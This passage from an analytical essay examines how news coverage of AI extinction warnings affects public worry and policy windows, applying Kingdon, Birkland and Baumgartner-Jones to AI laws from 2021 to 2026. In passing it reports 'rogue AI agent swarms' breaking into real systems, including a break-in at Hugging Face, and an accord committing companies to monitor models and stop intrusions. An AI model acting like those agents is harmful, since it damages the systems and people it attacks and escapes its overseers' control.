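coverage this week = d + e × (coverage last week) + f × (worry last week)

If c is clearly above zero and f is not, coverage leads worry. If only f is above zero, editors are following the public. But an event such as the July break-in at Hugging Face could increase both coverage and worry, so the equations would need a term for incidents. The bigger obstacle is that most polls on AI appear monthly at best, so a two-week media storm can begin and end between two of them.

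Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't is quicker but unreliable, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The polls do allow a rough upper estimate. If coverage caused the entire 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos series, and influenced only the 69% who followed the story, worry rose among them by

3 / 0.69 ≈ 4.3 points

That is a modest change for one of the biggest AI stories in years. The true effect on the followers could be larger if something else was lowering worry at the same time, or if the sample understated the rise by chance.

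People can also become worried by using AI themselves. In YouGov's April 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. But frequent users probably also read more about AI, and they may be disproportionately young. Neither survey followed people over time to see whether using AI made them more worried.

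The case for direct experience is stronger for worry about jobs, since workers can learn about the risk when their employer buys an AI system, without reading about it in the news. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose by 7 points in a year to 27%. Gallup published this figure a week after Coxon resigned, so most of the rise must have come before the resignation.

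No one has experienced extinction, so it is a better subject than jobs for testing the effect of coverage. Researchers could ask the same people about both every week for a year. If worry about extinction jumps during media storms and falls afterwards, while worry about jobs rises steadily even in weeks with little coverage, then coverage is probably driving the worry about extinction and experience the worry about jobs. If both jump together, people may be reacting to the word "AI".

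## When does news attention open a policy window?

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on AI within three days of Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Almost three months later, Congress had passed no law on the most advanced models. This would not surprise political scientists who study how problems reach governments, though they disagree about how much news coverage helps.

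### Three accounts of policy change

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews about health and transport policy with people in and around the US government in the late 1970s. Kingdon argued that three "streams" run through government largely independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials currently think they should act on. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists draft and revise for years, often before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups.

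A policy window opens when a change in the problem or politics stream gives advocates a chance to connect both streams to a policy proposal. It closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when an attempt to act fails, when the event that opened it no longer gets attention, or when nobody has a workable proposal.

Kingdon had expected journalists to matter more than they did. Interviewees described the media as important in only 26% of his interviews, compared with 84% for interest groups. He thought reporters mostly magnified what was already happening in government, and moved from story to story too quickly to do much more. His interviewees may have understated the media's influence, since officials would probably rather credit their own judgement than a newspaper's.

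Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies focusing events, using earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as cases. A focusing event is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials learn of the event at about the same time as the public, so they can't prepare a response in private. Congress had argued over oil pollution bills since the 1970s, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989.

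A forecast of extinction is not a focusing event, because nothing has happened yet. The July break-in at Hugging Face fits the definition well. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal fits it only partly, because the government learned of it months after it happened.

Most policies hardly change for years. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain this by "policy monopolies", small groups of officials, companies and experts who control a subject while the public thinks well of it. If the subject's image worsens, opponents can take it to other committees, courts or state governments, and policy may then change very fast. Their main example is civil nuclear power. American press coverage turned from enthusiastic to critical in the late 1960s and 1970s, more congressional committees began holding hostile hearings, and orders for new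 reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

That example suggests that a single event deserves less credit, and that news plays a larger role than Kingdon gives it. Baumgartner and Jones argue that a change in the tone of coverage attracts new participants, whose involvement produces more coverage. Birkland argues that news spreads word of an event, but that the groups that exploit the event contribute most to policy change. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues found that each front-page story has a larger effect on congressional hearings during a media storm, which supports Baumgartner and Jones. But hearings are not binding, so Kingdon could accept this finding and still doubt that news decides what becomes law.

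### How long does a window last?

The half-life formula described earlier gives a rough answer. If coverage peaks at a share s0, halves every h days and stops mattering to legislators below a share c, the window lasts

T = h × log₂(s0 / c)

The invented lawsuit in the earlier example peaked at 4% of coverage, and its share then halved every 10 days. If legislators lose interest when the share falls below 0.5%, as the editors did, the policy window lasts 30 days from the peak. Doubling the peak would add only 10 days, and even a peak of 100% would keep the window open for only about 76 days.

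Real AI laws have mostly taken much longer.

| Law | First public draft or bill | Final approval | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | 1,149 |
| California's frontier AI law, counted from the bill its governor vetoed in 2024 | February 2024 | September 2025 | 600 |
| US Take It Down Act, on intimate images, including AI fakes | June 2024 | May 2025 | 335 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | 93 |
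| Colorado's AI Act | April 2024 | May 2024 | 37 |

Colorado is the exception. Its legislators adapted a bill that Connecticut's senate had been working on, with help from a multistate group of lawmakers.

A ready draft matters more than a higher peak in news coverage because it removes the drafting stage. Suppose a legislature needs 90 days to write a bill and 25 to pass it. Without a draft, it needs 115 days, and coverage would have to peak at about 1,450% of all news to keep the window open that long, which is impossible. With a draft, it needs 25 days, and the original 4% peak is enough.

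Congress had been divided over guns for decades, but it passed a gun safety law that President Biden signed on 25 June 2022, 32 days after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The law was modest, and its negotiators relied heavily on ideas that had circulated for years.

The calculation simplifies a lot. Nobody has measured the threshold at which legislators stop paying attention, and they can keep working on a bill after reporters have stopped covering the issue, as they did for more than a year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The table also includes only bills that passed. If a window closes before a bill passes, a later event may reopen it, and legislators can then return to the existing draft.

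### The 2023 wave

Two warnings in 2023, the pause letter of March and the extinction statement of 30 May, reached governments quickly. Eight days after the statement, Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, which met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The government had already promised £100 million in April for a taskforce on advanced models, which later became the AI Safety Institute. At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it created no legal duties.

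The American executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained models using more than a set amount of computing power, and to share the results of safety tests. Biden's staff could write it in months because they had material to build on. The White House had published a set of principles for AI in October 2022, and in January 2023 a federal standards agency had issued guidance on managing AI risk that Congress had asked for in a law passed two years earlier. But a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without Congress, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

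The EU AI Act came closest to turning the 2023 alarm into lasting law, but the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, more than two years before the extinction statement. That draft regulated AI by its use, for example in hiring or policing. Member states had added provisions on general-purpose models by early December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release. The pause letter had a direct effect in April 2023, when several members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act published a reply. They shared some of the letter's concerns, though they found parts of it alarmist, and promised rules for very powerful AI.

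Those rules almost failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that the makers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The compromise reached in December put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most powerful. The wave of news coverage in 2023 therefore changed one chapter of a law that Europe would probably have passed anyway. The European elections of June 2024 also gave negotiators a deadline unrelated to the news, which kept them working long after coverage of the two warnings had faded.

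It is hard to separate the warnings' effect on policy from that of ChatGPT itself. China published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and finished them in July, but they dealt mainly with content, data and security, and extended earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. A product as impressive as ChatGPT would have been reason enough to write them, even without the warnings.

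Congress responded mostly with hearings and forums, and passed no law on advanced models. Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and Senate leaders held nine closed forums with company heads, researchers and campaigners that autumn. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for licensing advanced models that September, and were still trying to get a bill to a vote three years later.

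### Washington after September 2026

Congress passed no AI legislation in September 2026, but not for lack of proposals. Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) found that members had already introduced dozens of AI bills by 14 September. One, from Hawley and Blumenthal, would set up a federal programme to assess AI systems. Another, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require a human-activated "kill switch". In June, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte had released a broader draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

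Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that the warnings revived these proposals and brought some unlikely allies together. Solender notes that big bipartisan laws, including the 2022 gun law, now usually pass in response to crises. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that members of both parties demanded action and that Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session.

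Kingdon's politics stream was missing. Trump opposed regulation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation. Both parties were also divided internally. In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) saw the best hope in Senate Commerce Committee talks, which OpenAI supported more than its rivals did. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to avoid that requirement by seeking unanimous consent for his kill-switch bill, though any one senator could object. He told Everett and Gold, for *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026), that without such consent an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably until the new Congress.

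The election also left Congress little time to act. When the warnings broke, the House had four working days left before a six-week recess lasting until after the vote on 3 November. If coverage peaked on 15 September and the window lasted 30 days, as in the calculation above, the window closed in mid-October, and the House was due to sit on only a few of those days. Doubling the peak would have kept the window open until 25 October, but the House would have been in recess for all ten extra days. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Johnson gave the remaining floor time to a narrower bill on data centres, the AI issue causing trouble in members' own districts.

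The White House could move faster, because it didn't need a vote.

| What happened | Days after the resignation | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of members of Congress call for action | 3 | None |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar present a bill to ban superintelligence | 15 | None unless Congress passes it |
| Trump and six companies sign a safety accord | 21 | Voluntary |
| Trump orders agencies to say "super intelligence", not "artificial intelligence" | 21 | Binds federal agencies |
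| Trump announces a task force, the Super Intelligence Force | 26 | Sets up a body to oversee the accord |
| The task force and the companies agree the accord's first deadlines | 86 | Voluntary |

According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised in the accord to monitor their models, stop them breaking into other systems, hire independent auditors and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) links it to growing pressure over rogue AI agents and to a backlash against data centres that threatened Republicans in the midterms. Trump had called the danger a hoax only 15 days before he signed, but these pressures gave him political reasons to be seen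 acting even if he had not changed his mind. The executive order on vocabulary, described in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), was the most binding of the quick responses, but it regulated only official language.

An accord like this may close a window. Kingdon observed that pressure drops once officials can say they have dealt with a problem, and on the day of the signing Johnson offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, told reporters the accord was only a start, and later events partly support him. The task force, first described in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force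 gets to work* (2026). In December it got the companies to agree to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for safety controls in place by the end of January. By then the resignation had long been off the front pages. This fits the pattern Downs described, in which an agency created during the alarm carries on after it. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

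Johnson gave another reason for not legislating, which complicates the case for keeping drafts ready. According to Duball, he said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of a House task force on AI, which had reported only in December 2024. A draft on oil spills can still be usable after 14 years, but one on AI may be out of date in two, so its drafters have to keep revising it even when the subject is out of the news.

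### The election as an opening

The midterms pushed AI aside in the autumn, then changed the politics stream far more than the warnings had. Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027, although AI had rarely been the headline issue of the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Many of them had been describing AI since September as something to tackle in the next Congress, and Lieu wanted a select committee on it. In the illustrative calculation, a story that peaked at 4% of coverage in mid-September would have about 0.002% by January, so the resignation won't be the cause of any window that opens that month.

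The warnings may still affect what legislation passes. By 4 December there were three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026): Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by two Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

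That last point is a large change from June, when Trahan and Obernolte's draft did override them. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The bill became stronger and lost its Republican co-author, and it is impossible to tell how much of this came from the warnings and how much from Democrats expecting to be in charge. Any of the three bills would also need some Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

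Laws also take time to come into force. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would start at the end of 2028, about a year before the end of the decade that Coxon had warned about.

### California, the European Union and the United Nations

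California's calendar was even less favourable than Washington's. In even-numbered years its legislative session ends on 31 August, eight days before Coxon resigned, so only the governor could still act, by signing or vetoing bills already passed. But since January 2026 a state law had required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Duball notes that a class action over the Hugging Face break-in invokes this law as well as an older one on computer fraud, and in November California itself sued OpenAI over the break-in. Courts can therefore respond to an event while legislators are away, but only by applying existing laws.

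The EU was in a similar position. The Commission could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. This gave it its strongest powers over OpenAI and Anthropic five weeks before the resignation, but legislators had set the date in 2024. Any case the Commission brings over that summer's incidents will rest on a law it first proposed in 2021. The September warnings do not seem to have led to any new European law. Before them, the Commission had been trying to loosen the Act, and in November 2025 it proposed delaying some of the duties on high-risk uses of AI.

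At the United Nations, the visible results in both waves were mostly speeches, panels and resolutions. After the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, the Secretary-General appointed an advisory body, and in March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on safe AI. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Council, and Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements. The climate change convention took about 17 months to negotiate and nearly two more years to come into force, and countries did not agree on the first binding emissions targets until 1997. No plausible peak in news coverage would last that long, so an AI treaty would need regularly scheduled meetings to keep governments working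 on it.

### Law without attention, and attention without good law

Some of the most consequential AI rules were made without a wave of news attention. In October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China on national security grounds. China finished its rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media the following month. Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies have most influence over rules the public isn't watching, because politicians then depend on the companies' expertise and have little to lose by following it. If that is right, rule-making can continue after attention falls, but companies will have more influence over it. That matters for the accord, whose details the companies are now working out with the task force.

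The Trump administration's controls may be another example. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Yet Gold reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) that in October, after weeks of heavy coverage of AI risk, Democrats were still asking the White House to publish its AI framework.

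In 2024, a California bill that would have made AI developers liable for some catastrophic harms drew celebrities, company heads and members of Congress into a national dispute, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a second bill that had caused much less controversy. That bill was narrower and required less of companies, so the reduced controversy may not explain why he signed it.

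Intense news attention can also produce bad law. The standard British example is the Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991, which ministers took through Parliament about two months after a pit bull mauled a six-year-old girl. It banned types of dog that owners and police found hard to identify, and courts initially had to order banned dogs destroyed. Parliament relaxed that rule in 1997. Superintelligence is even harder to identify. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban it permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Penalties would include prison sentences of up to 20 years (Global News, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*), so developers would need to know exactly what the law prohibits.

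Attention to an extreme forecast can also damage its supporters' credibility. One senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring such predictions to Congress usually undermine themselves. The president's denial gave Republicans a reason to treat the subject as the other side's issue. Both reactions came despite polls showing widespread alarm.

Governments may have been responding more to the hacking than to the forecasts. In the letter to congressional leaders that Solender quotes, Hawley and Blumenthal argued from "rogue AI agent swarms" that had attacked real systems, and the accord included a promise that models would not break into other people's computers. Neither the letter's main argument nor the accord's four commitments depended on a 10% chance of extinction. This fits Birkland's account better than one in which a frightening forecast drives policy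 by itself. The senators may have been just as worried about extinction and chosen the argument that colleagues would find easier to accept. But the break-in was two months old by then, and Congress had not moved on it before the warnings made AI the week's main story. The forecast may therefore have drawn attention to AI, while the incident provided the reason to act.

Security advice can work without television news first worrying the public. In early December the National Security Agency, which protects the US government's communications, urged immediate action to upgrade encryption after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new findings, according to Hashim and colleagues. The agency was acting on specific weaknesses the companies had reported to it.
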